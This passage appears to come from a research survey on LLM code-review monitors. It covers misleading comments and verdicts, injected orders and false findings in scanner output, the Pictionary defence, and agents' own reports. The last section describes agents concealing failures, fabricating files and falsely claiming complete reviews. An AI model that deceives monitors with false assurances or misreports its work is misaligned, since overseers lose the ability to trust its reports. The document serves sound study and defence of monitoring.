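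| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, false assurances | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 92% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89% | 93% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96% | 92% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 71% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 72% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53% | 58% | 12 | 17 |

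None of the differences is statistically significant. Over all 773 comparisons, the models missed 48 flaws in the commented code that they had found in the bare code, and found 53 that they had missed in the bare code, so these comments are unlikely to have had a large average effect.

The tests on individual models are weaker evidence. To reach the usual threshold for significance, each of the first five models would have had to miss at least six more flaws and find no new ones. The last three changed their verdicts on 22 to 29 programs each, so they would have needed a net loss of 11 to 13. Thornton also ran each test only once, so some of the changes may be random.

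Thornton traced most of the apparent benefit of the elaborate comments to the choice of programs. Those comments appeared only on the first 30 programs, which included no Java, and the commercial models found 98% of the flaws in those programs without any comments. Accurate comments that warned of the flaw raised detection by three points at most. Most of the flaws were apparently so easy to see that comments did little to help or hinder the models.

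Thornton also tried removing the comments before review, and concluded that this hurts weaker models by taking away useful context. The evidence for that is thin, resting mainly on DeepSeek Chat, which fell from 93% to 89%, the same score it had on bare code. A difference of that size was within chance in the main comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the removal. More importantly, the comments Thornton removed were the deceptive ones, so the test can't show what a monitor loses without honest comments.

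Telling the models to treat comments as untrusted reduced the newly missed flaws from 14 to 4 among the commercial models. Giving them a conventional scanner's findings to verify worked best, and they found 97% of flaws that way, but Thornton had already confirmed that such scanners could detect every flaw in the set.

### Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues used code from real projects: 435 flawed C and C++ functions, each with its repaired version, plus 970 flawed pieces of Python and 1,242 of Java. They left the code unchanged and varied a statement in the request for review. They attributed the code to an author with a strong or weak reputation, described the purpose of the review differently, or reported that an earlier check had found the code safe or vulnerable. Each kind of statement had reassuring and alarming versions.

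They measure susceptibility as the difference between the shares of flaws a model found with the alarming and reassuring versions, divided by the share it found with a neutral request. Average susceptibility across eight models was 18.4% for author reputation, 33.2% for task wording and 23.5% for an earlier verdict.

Part of each gap can come from the alarming version raising detection, so these figures can overstate the share of flaws that a reassuring statement hides. Mistral Small 3 flagged 82% of the flawed C and C++ functions with a neutral request, 64% when the request named a principal security engineer as the author, and 88% when it named a newly hired junior developer. Reassurance therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gap between the senior and junior versions.

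The largest of the three averages is the least relevant to written claims, because the company that runs a monitor normally writes its instructions, and checking that code follows a guideline is a different job from looking for violations. But the result is useful to anyone writing those instructions. A sentence about how recognising safe code avoids delays cut detection in C and C++ by an average of 25 points, while one about the damage from a missed flaw hardly changed it.

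Earlier verdicts more closely resemble what a monitor encounters in practice. Each cell below shows the percentage of flawed C and C++ functions that the model flagged, followed by the percentage of repaired functions that it flagged.

| Model | No earlier verdict | Earlier verdict "safe" | Earlier verdict "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52 / 49 | 28 / 23 | 69 / 68 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39 / 38 | 21 / 20 | 49 / 44 |
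| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 / 63 | 61 / 51 | 89 / 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 / 86 | 90 / 89 | 81 / 78 |

The two numbers rise and fall together, so the verdict mainly moved the decision criterion. But even with no earlier verdict, the models could barely tell a flawed function from its repaired version (d′ ranged from 0.03 for Qwen3 Coder to 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). So the experiment can't show whether the same statements would harm a monitor that was good at the task.

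GPT-5.2 flagged code less often when told it was vulnerable, as if it distrusted whoever made the claim. Naming a security engineer or a junior developer as the author barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's average results, but the model missed 12 flaws only when the engineer was named and 15 others only when the junior developer was.

A shift in the criterion can be reasonable. If a reliable scanner has reported a flaw, a monitor should be readier to flag the code, which means it will also flag more sound code. Shahriar and colleagues attached the same verdict to both flawed and repaired functions, so the verdict carried no information, but the models could not have detected this.

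The models' explanations are harder to defend. GPT-5.2 flagged nine flawed functions only when the request named the security engineer. It identified the real flaw in two of them and was partly right about two more. In the other five it gave a plausible but wrong reason. A monitor that relies on someone else's verdict should report this, because a programmer who is told about an invented flaw will waste time looking for it.

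### Why the results differ

Both experiments included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, and the results were similar for the first two. Thornton's false assurances lowered GPT-5.2's detection rate by about one percentage point and left Gemini's unchanged. In Shahriar and colleagues' C and C++ tests, an explicit "safe" verdict left GPT-5.2's rate unchanged and lowered Gemini's from 92% to 88%. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 72% to 71% in Thornton's test, but from 52% to 28% in Shahriar and colleagues' tests.

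Statistical power doesn't explain Llama's results, because a fall of 24 points would almost certainly have shown up in Thornton's test too. Shahriar and colleagues compared 435 to 1,242 flawed pieces of code at a time, against Thornton's 100, so they could detect small effects that Thornton would have missed. This helps to explain why 133 of their 144 gaps were significant.

The difficulty of the code probably explains more. When a short program plainly pastes a visitor's input into a query, a comment has to outweigh strong evidence in the code. In the real C and C++ functions, Llama was close to guessing, so even a weak cue could change its answer. Shahriar and colleagues found something similar in their data. Author reputation produced an average gap of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about a program's state, such as a possible division by zero, and 9 points for flaws with a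 recognisable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. In Thornton's experiment, the false assurances misled more than one model on only one program, which had a flaw in a multi-step permission check.

Thornton also put the claims in comments inside the code under review, while Shahriar and colleagues put them in the request, as though the person asking for the review were vouching for them. A model has more reason to trust its user than an unknown programmer. Shahriar and colleagues also told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning first, and to explain the answer in ten words at most, which may have made the models rely more on what the request suggested. Thornton compared reassuring claims with no claims, while the headline figures from Shahriar and colleagues compare reassuring claims with alarming ones, which naturally produces a larger gap.

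An experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They gave six models 497 real files, half of them flawed, with a median length of 707 lines. When the request asserted that a file was free of a particular type of flaw, the share of flawed files flagged fell from 97% to 4% for GPT-4o mini, from 97% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 96% to 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, though this last drop could be chance. A milder suggestion that the code was secure lowered the share by about two points for each of the two Claude 4.5 models. Long, real code therefore doesn't make every model easy to mislead, and the strength of the assertion matters a great deal.

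The assurance even made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate. The share of repaired files it flagged fell from 96% to 55%, a larger drop than for the flawed files. This doesn't show that the assurance was informative, because a monitor that flags nearly everything can become more accurate by flagging less.

In the tests described here, neither Thornton nor Shahriar and colleagues adapted their wording to the model's replies. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that text adapted to a reviewer suppressed most correct reports, while a fixed comment suppressed only 3% to 17%. Thornton's result is reassuring about stale comments and low-effort lies, but a company shouldn't rely on it against a determined author. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also found that separating the code from comments that can't be checked against it generally protects a reviewer better than telling it to distrust comments.

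### What honest comments contribute

Comments can mislead a reviewer, but deleting them all can make flaws harder to identify. In *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges*, Rahman, Samiha and colleagues (2026) built a program that moves digital assets between blockchains and made four flawed versions, each missing a security check. Five open models, one of them in two configurations, reviewed the code with and without its original comments. They named the actual flaw in 24% of 2,400 runs without comments, compared with 60% when the comments were included.

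Much of that gain came from comments that gave the answer away. For two of the flaws, a comment at the vulnerable function described the missing check. For another flaw, which no comment mentioned, correct diagnoses fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. Programmers seldom describe their own security holes in comments, so 60% probably overstates the value of ordinary comments. The result does show that a monitor should read comments that admit a flaw, since dishonest authors have little motive to fake them. A flag alone was weak evidence of a flaw in this experiment, because without comments five of the six configurations flagged the secure program in at least 93% of runs.

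Comments also help models repair code. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), the share of DeepSeek-Coder's repairs that exactly matched the correct one rose from 5% to 13% when a version trained on commented code could read comments during the test. Training on commented code helped most of the small models in *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025), though some became less accurate.

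Comments are perhaps most useful when they state what the code is for. A function that gives every customer a 10% discount contains no visible error, but it is wrong if the discount was meant only for members, as its documentation might say. The documentation could equally be out of date, so the monitor can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, but not whether to correct the code or the documentation.

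Current models detect such contradictions unevenly. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) introduced faults into the documentation, the code or both for 456 real Java methods. Seven models reported a conflict in 67% to 94% of cases when the documentation was at fault. Detection was 21 to 43 percentage points lower when only the code was faulty than when both were. The models also raised false alarms on 6% to 39% of the untouched methods. Even when they detected a conflict, none reliably ranked faulty code as less trustworthy.

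This weakness matters for a monitor because it needs to catch faulty code that comes with a sensible description. The monitor could instead treat documentation as a list of requirements to test the code against. If it reads "only members receive the discount", it should look for the line that checks membership rather than assume the code does what the sentence says.

Shahriar and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, but haven't tested it. A reviewer could first judge security without the author's description and commit message, then read them to judge whether the change does what the author intended. They note that author names and branch names are easy to drop because they contribute little, while descriptions can explain a purpose or an assumption that the diff doesn't show.

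### A fact that only the comment contains

Suppose the online shop adds code that requests refunds through a payment company and resends any request that gets no reply within ten seconds. The first request may have arrived, with only the reply delayed, so the shop seems to risk paying the customer twice. A comment above the code reads "the payment company pays each refund number only once." The comment is true, so resending the request won't pay the customer twice, but nothing else in the shop's files mentions this fact because it concerns another company's system.

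A monitor that never sees the comment will probably flag the code. If the programmer responds by removing the second attempt, some customers won't get their money. A filter that deletes every comment that can't be confirmed from the code would cause the same problem. But a monitor that simply trusts the comment would approve this code even if the comment were false.

The monitor should start with the code alone and work out what its safety depends on, which in this case is whether a repeated request can produce a second payment. It can then read the comment as a proposed answer and check each part separately. The monitor can check in the code whether both requests carry the same refund number. If the program creates a new number for every attempt, the customer gets paid twice even though the comment is true.

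The code doesn't show how the payment company behaves, so the monitor has to check the company's documentation or send the same refund twice to the company's test system. If either confirms the comment, the monitor should approve the change and record where it found the confirmation. If it can't do either, it should pass the change to a person and ask only whether the comment is correct. A general warning about duplicate payments would leave the person to repeat the whole analysis. For refunds of a few dollars that the shop could easily recover, it might be better to approve the change without asking.

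Now suppose instead that the payment company pays every request it receives, and that a programmer who has since left the shop wrote a comment warning of this three years ago. Today's change adds the second attempt just below that comment. Retrying after a timeout is normal practice, so without the comment a monitor would probably approve the change. With it, the monitor should flag the change before checking anything else. The programmer had no stake in today's approval, and if the warning is out of date, the shop loses only the time it takes to find out. The monitor can use the project's version history, which records when each line was added, to distinguish this comment from one that came with the change. If the change deletes the warning, the monitor should still ask whether the warning is true.

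## Tool output that gives orders or reports false findings

To check a claim like the one about refunds, a monitor usually has to run a tool or fetch a document, and the result comes back as more text. If the monitor runs a scanner on the online shop's order page, the report might include an instruction for reviewers to approve the change without looking further. It might also include a false finding, for instance that line 12 checks that the order number is a whole number when it doesn't. Developers have worked for years to stop models from obeying stray instructions, but that work does little to stop a model from believing a false finding.

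### Orders in the data

Prompt injection is text placed in the data a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that outsiders could compromise real applications this way. An attacker without access to the model can plant the text in something it will read, such as a web page or an email.

The usual remedy is to rank the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed training models to do this, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a full ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its messages to the model, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's, then default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages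 have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them. Otherwise, any instructions they contain "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

A user who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the project's instruction files and relevant comments, so OpenAI lets the model judge which orders the user would want it to follow. The model should ignore orders unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask before doing anything that might have serious side effects. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. A monitor should probably be stricter than a coding assistant, because the author of the work it is reviewing may also have written the project's instruction file.

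In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the document that reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it also has a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

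These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that its models don't yet fully behave as described, partly because training can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches models something unintended.

### Why the ranking misses false findings

Under the rule for tool output, a monitor treats an order as information. If the scanner's report contains an instruction for reviewers to approve the change, the monitor learns only that the report contains it, which is a good reason to ask who added it. The rule doesn't help with a false finding, which is already information. A false finding doesn't conflict with anything the user asked for, and it appears where findings belong. A monitor can therefore follow the ranking perfectly and still believe a false report that line 12 checks the order number.

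An example in OpenAI's document shows how easy it is to confuse the two problems. A developer asks the model whether a comment on a blog post is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is extremely relevant and definitely not spam. The document presents this as a malicious instruction, but the added sentence is a false assurance and gives no order. The model can get the answer right because the comment is obviously an advertisement. If a less obvious spammer had written only that they were a happy customer, the ranking would not have helped the model.

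Developers recognise that models also need guidance on what to believe. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* sums up its advice on unreliable sources by saying that a model should follow instructions only from those entitled to give them and accept information only from sources it trusts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But a monitor normally trusts its scanner, with good reason, and still needs a way to catch the scanner's occasional mistakes.

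### Turning text into a picture

When two instructions conflict, models are much more likely to follow one given as text than one shown in a picture. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying "HELLO" and replying "GOODBYE". Six models followed a single instruction almost every time, whether it came as text or as a picture of text, so they could read the pictures. When one instruction in a pair came as text and the other as a picture, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

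Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence called Pictionary. Before a tool's output reaches the model, software converts it into a picture of black text on a white background. Instructions from the developer and user still arrive as text.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel booking while some tool outputs contain injected orders. Each cell gives the percentage with ordinary text, then with pictures. The middle column covers only banking tasks and pools all the attacks that two automated methods and seven human experts found. A case in that column counts as lost if any of the attacks worked.

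| Model | Seven fixed attacks succeed | Any discovered attack succeeds | User's task completed under fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 14.3 → 11.9 | 90.4 → 90.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 97.6 → 9.5 | 70.5 → 62.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 16.7 | 92.7 → 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2 → 7.7 | 83.3 → 31.0 | 71.4 → 64.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 77.8 → 40.0 | 84.7 → 84.4 |
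| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0 → 49.2 | 100.0 → 97.8 | 63.8 → 52.0 |

With ordinary text, Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost immune to the fixed attacks, but at least one of the discovered attacks worked in nearly every case. A company that tests its monitor only against a fixed list could therefore badly overestimate the monitor's resistance. Against the pooled attacks, pictures protected Claude Haiku 4.5 well but hardly protected Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at all.

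The protection seems to come from training. Developers mainly use text to teach models to follow instructions, while training images are mostly things to describe or answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after this training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of injected orders rose from 2% to 69% in text, but only from 0% to 5% in pictures. The researchers then trained three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, and the success rate of injected orders in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A model that learns to operate a computer from screenshots might lose the protection in the same way.

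Pictures can also be less reliable than text when exact characters matter. On a benchmark of real software repairs, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. One misread character can spoil an edit, and a monitor could misread a line number or a variable name in a scanner's report. The defence also doesn't stop orders in screenshots or scanned documents, which are already pictures.

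Pictionary deliberately keeps the content readable. In a separate test, models answered questions about documents almost as accurately from pictures as from text, and some did better. So a monitor that receives the scanner's report as a picture can still read that line 12 checks the order number. Zhang and colleagues measured whether models obeyed orders, but didn't test whether pictures also made them less likely to believe false claims. If pictures did have that effect, they would presumably make the monitor less likely to believe true findings too. Filters that search for injected orders would also leave a false finding in place, because it contains no order.

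### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested false findings. They built a program that reads a C or C++ function and lists the operations that could go wrong, such as reading from an array or dividing by a variable. The program's notes on each operation list the checks that always happen first (assurances) and anything the function fails to guarantee (alarms).

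One function in the experiment uses a number as an array index without checking whether it is negative. The repaired version adds that check. A true note about the flawed version says the check is missing, while a false assurance says it is on line 12. Line 12 only returns an error value, so anyone who looks there can see that the assurance is wrong.

The functions came from PrimeVul, a collection of real security repairs that contains each flawed function and its repaired version. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs, divided into four sets with no pairs in common, and ran 16,572 reviews with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. (A configuration is a model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.) They kept the code the same and changed the notes that came with it:

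- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations near the repair
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances that a missing check exists, for flawed functions
- false alarms that an existing check is missing, for repaired functions

The main comparisons are between false and true notes about the same operations in the same function, so the mere presence of notes can't explain a difference. But each false note also removes true information. Liu and Gao created the false assurances by replacing true warnings about the flaw, so a model that then misses the flaw may have believed the assurance or may just have needed the warning. The false alarms replaced true information about a check, so a model that then reports a nonexistent flaw may have believed the alarm or may just have needed that information.

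True notes on their own barely helped. Giving the models all the notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and giving them only the notes about operations near the repair raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 6 points, but both gains could be chance.

### Measuring deference in both directions

Accuracy is a poor measure of how far models defer to notes. A model that calls nearly every function vulnerable will seem to resist false assurances, and false alarms can hardly push it any further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far a false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

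Δ_as = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ_al = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ_as − Δ_al

The assurance shift, Δ_as, uses flawed functions, and the alarm shift, Δ_al, uses repaired ones. Each ranges from −1 to 1. A shift of 1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, 0 means they had the same effect as true notes, and a negative value means they moved verdicts away from their claim. The asymmetry, A, is positive when models defer to false assurances more than to false alarms.

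Suppose a monitor calls 20 of 100 flawed functions safe when it has true notes and 35 when it has false assurances. The assurance shift is 0.15. If it calls 40 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable with true notes and 34 with false alarms, the alarm shift is −0.06. The asymmetry is 0.15 − (−0.06) = 0.21.

The alarm shift only partly corrects for a model's tendency to call code vulnerable. A model that already calls 95% of repaired functions vulnerable can't have an alarm shift above 0.05, however easily false findings sway it.

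### What the false notes did

The table gives percentages for the first four configurations. Arrows run from the result with true notes to the result with false ones. The last two columns show how often a model's answer disputed a false note, based on a simple search for phrases such as "false positive".

| Configuration | Flaws found, with assurances | Repaired functions cleared, with alarms | Disputes false assurance | Disputes false alarm |
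|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 → 64 | 67 → 79 | 28 | 80 |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87 → 90 | 37 → 55 | 14 | 49 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97 → 83 | 29 → 32 | 7 | 26 |
| qwen-plus | 88 → 87 | 31 → 39 | 45 | 36 |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and find only one that it had missed. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is a little larger but is based on only 29 functions, so it could be chance. False alarms made none of the four models less accurate, and made deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash clearly more accurate. This may be because a model that reads that a check is missing looks for it, finds it, and becomes surer that the function is safe than when the notes simply listed the check.

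Liu and Gao invented their measure after seeing these results, so they needed new data to test it. Before running seven more models, they wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. No outsider confirmed when they did this, but the models were new to the experiment. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

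Four of the seven missed significantly more flaws when given false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Kimi-K2.6 was the only exception to this asymmetry in the new group. It called 79% of functions vulnerable with true notes and hardly reacted to false notes of either kind.

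A general change in models' willingness to flag code can't explain why false alarms backfired. In code-review tests by Shahriar and colleagues, a bare statement that earlier analysis had found a function vulnerable made most models more willing to flag it, whether or not it had a flaw. That statement didn't identify where in the code to look, whereas a model can compare a note that a particular check is missing with the code itself.

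### Does an assurance end the search?

Liu and Gao suggest that models start searching when they receive an alarm and stop when they receive an assurance. After an alarm, the models typically went to the operation, quoted the check and dismissed the alarm. After an assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and moved on to other parts of the function. Earlier tests on short Python programs also suggest that the models don't usually misread code when they look at it. None of the 337 statements deepseek-chat made about the structure of those programs was wrong.

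But false assurances may simply be harder to refute. The model can refute a false alarm by finding one check, but to refute a false assurance it may have to make sure that the check isn't anywhere in the function. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat only to check claims against the code, not to judge whether the function was safe.

| Claim | Number | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
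| False assurance | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| True alarm | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

The model refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. So it could have caught many of the false assurances it accepted during ordinary reviews, which supports the idea that it often didn't check.

Difficulty still seems to account for part of the gap. The 79% is an average over several kinds of false alarm. The model refuted 70% of alarms about a supposedly missing check on an arbitrarily chosen operation, 93% of those carried over from the flawed version of a function, and all of those about a supposedly missing check on an operation near the repair. The false assurances all concerned operations near the repair, so 93% to 100% is probably a fairer comparison with their 76%. The model also did better on false alarms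 when whole functions were counted. Among 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, it refuted every false assurance in 36 flawed functions and every false alarm in 48 repaired ones.

The last row of the table is worrying for a monitor because the model also rejected 45% of the true alarms. If a refutation counts as a detection, discriminability (d′) is about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms. The model therefore separated true assurances from false ones very well, but was much worse with alarms. Its resistance to false alarms may come partly from a habit of dismissing alarms in general. It may also have dismissed some true alarms because the missing check did no harm in that function. A monitor that uses such a checker can treat a refuted assurance as probably false, but it shouldn't drop an alarm just because the checker rejected it.

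Qwen-plus doesn't fit the pattern. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and when it disputed an assurance, it judged the function correctly in 35 of 37 cases. Liu and Gao also mention other possible causes that their experiment can't rule out, such as a tendency to agree with statements that make the task smaller.

### An instruction that stopped working

If models already check alarms, a natural remedy is to make them check assurances too. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the same notes. For the most informative results, the table shows how much the percentage of flaws found changed when the notes contained false assurances. All but the last row are for deepseek-chat.

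| Remedy | Set of functions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Study | +11 |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Study | +18 |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | Held-out | +8 |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | Development | +5 |
| Check claims separately, hide the refuted ones | Development | +6 |
| Check claims separately, show the refuted ones | Development | +13 |
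| Check claims separately, show the refuted ones | Test | +12 |
| Check claims separately, show the refuted ones (qwen-plus) | Test | +6 |

Rewording the assurances appeared to help a lot on the first set of functions. Liu and Gao changed each note to state that the tool had reported a check and that the model should verify it, rather than that the check exists. The model then caught 16 flaws it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught, a result that would very rarely happen by chance. On new functions, it gained ten and lost five, which could easily be chance. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four remedies using the same 83 functions on which they measured its benefit, so luck had probably inflated the first result. A company that tries several prompts on its monitor and keeps the best one can overestimate that prompt's benefit in the same way.

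Printing the source line next to each note that cited it didn't help against false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. Deleting all assurances didn't help either, and when the notes were true and concerned the right operations, deleting them made the model miss 10 percentage points more flaws.

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao compared new remedies only on a development set, chose one, fixed their hypotheses, and then ran the test once on 300 pairs they hadn't used before. The remedy calls the model twice. In the first call, the model checks each claim against the code and quotes the line that decides it. In the second, it reviews the function with the confirmed notes and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts. Claims that the code neither confirms nor contradicts stay in the notes, marked as unconfirmed.

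On the test set, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. It found 23 flaws it had missed before and missed six it had found. With true notes about operations near the repair, its accuracy stayed the same. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84% under false assurances, but its detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Either change could be due to chance, though a checker that wrongly rejects true alarms could also cause such a drop.

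Showing the refuted claims worked better than hiding them. When the model reads that the code contradicts a claimed check, it learns exactly where a flaw might be, which it can't learn if the claim is removed. This extra information may also explain why the remedy raised deepseek-chat's score by 12 points, when false assurances had lowered it by only about 6 on the same set.

The remedy may look better in this experiment than it would in practice, because Liu and Gao put false assurances only on flawed functions, so every false assurance the checker caught pointed to a real flaw. Real tools also make mistakes about sound code. A scanner might cite the wrong line for a check that happens elsewhere, and a monitor that sees the claim listed as contradicted might then flag a sound function. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

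Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes did little against false assurances. But on the development set, it was the only remedy that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model received all of them. Combining it with separate checking didn't add the two benefits together.

### How far the result reaches

The size of the effect depends heavily on the functions as well as the model. False assurances didn't seem to affect qwen-plus on the study set, but it lost 11 points on the test set. Deepseek-chat lost 11 points on the study set and about 6 on the test set, though the smaller loss could be due to chance. When Liu and Gao pooled all the functions they had for each model, both models lost 8 points. They hadn't planned that analysis, but 8 points is probably a better guide for these two models than 19, the largest loss for any model in the experiment.

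None of the eleven configurations used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nine ran with reasoning switched off. The main tests used functions of at most 150 lines, with no access to the rest of the program. The researchers' own analyser produced the false notes, and the code shown to the model was enough to refute them. Errors in a commercial tool's report may be harder to catch, in which case models would defer to them more.

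The models also had a reason to trust the notes, because the standard prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which was untrue whenever the notes were false. That description applied equally to the alarms, and the models disputed those anyway, which makes the asymmetry between assurances and alarms more striking. The models might defer less if the prompt gave the tool's real error rate.

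When the scanner reports that line 12 validates the order number, the shop's monitor can use the separate check. It should look at line 12 in its own step and record what the line does before judging the page. Checking every assurance this way roughly doubles the number of model calls, so the shop might limit it to those the verdict depends on. If the scanner reports only "no problems found", the monitor has no specific line to check. To test that result, it has to trace the order number to the query, or send the scanner a copy of the page with a known flaw and see whether the scanner reports it.

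## An agent's account of its own work

A self-report is an agent's account of what it did, why, and whether it succeeded. A monitor may receive it as a final message, an explanation attached to an answer, or the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. Unlike a scanner, which reports on someone else's code, the agent is reporting on its own work. Developers often train agents to produce work that graders will accept, and this training can reward an agent for seeming to have succeeded.

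Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to make the order page reject malformed order numbers. The agent's final message reads, "The page now rejects malformed numbers and all tests pass." The monitor can compare this message with the code and the test log. If the agent also answers a question about a screenshot of the page and explains its answer, the monitor can compare the explanation with the screenshot. The agent might also write in its reasoning, "This test still fails, so I'll skip it." The monitor can confirm from the log that the agent skipped the test, but not why it did so.

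### False reports of success

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that each had an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They compared the agent's final report, R, with τ, the full record of what it did. For a goal g, the function Φ equals 1 if its input indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. A report counts as deceptive when

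Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

This means the agent reported success when the record shows failure, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| Obstacle | Agent conceals the problem | Agent fabricates the file |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file are broken | 63% | – |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76% | – |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 54% | – |
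| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 22% |
| The file to download does not exist | 61% | 45% |

In the third row, the agent used the similar file without mentioning the switch. The fabrication figures are conservative, because the researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. But they made the tasks fail on purpose, so the table shows how agents report failure, not how often they fail.

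Fixed answer formats caused part of the concealment. Many of the reading tasks required a multiple-choice answer or something similarly constrained, and removing that requirement cut concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. A company may therefore get more honest reports just by giving agents a place to report that they couldn't open the file. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but the three models still concealed 25% to 50% of failures.

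Agents also misreport work that they could have done properly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full, then checked each agent's tool calls to see which files it had looked at. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 53% of these runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

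Claude Fable 5 covered all the files in 47% of runs, more than any other model, but falsely claimed complete coverage in 74% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made such claims in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 66% it didn't mention that it had left anything out. A monitor that looked only for false sentences would miss those omissions and rate Grok-4.6 as fairly honest.

False reports are common in ordinary use too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They also collected cases in which a developer objected to a claim and the agent admitted the problem. Of the claims they could classify, 69% overstated success.

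In one of these cases, a developer asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this would ensure they existed. But the code discarded every command it should have run, because each one began with a comment. The developer learned this only after restarting the server and getting the same errors. The agent had made the edit, so a monitor that checked only whether the code had changed would have found nothing wrong.

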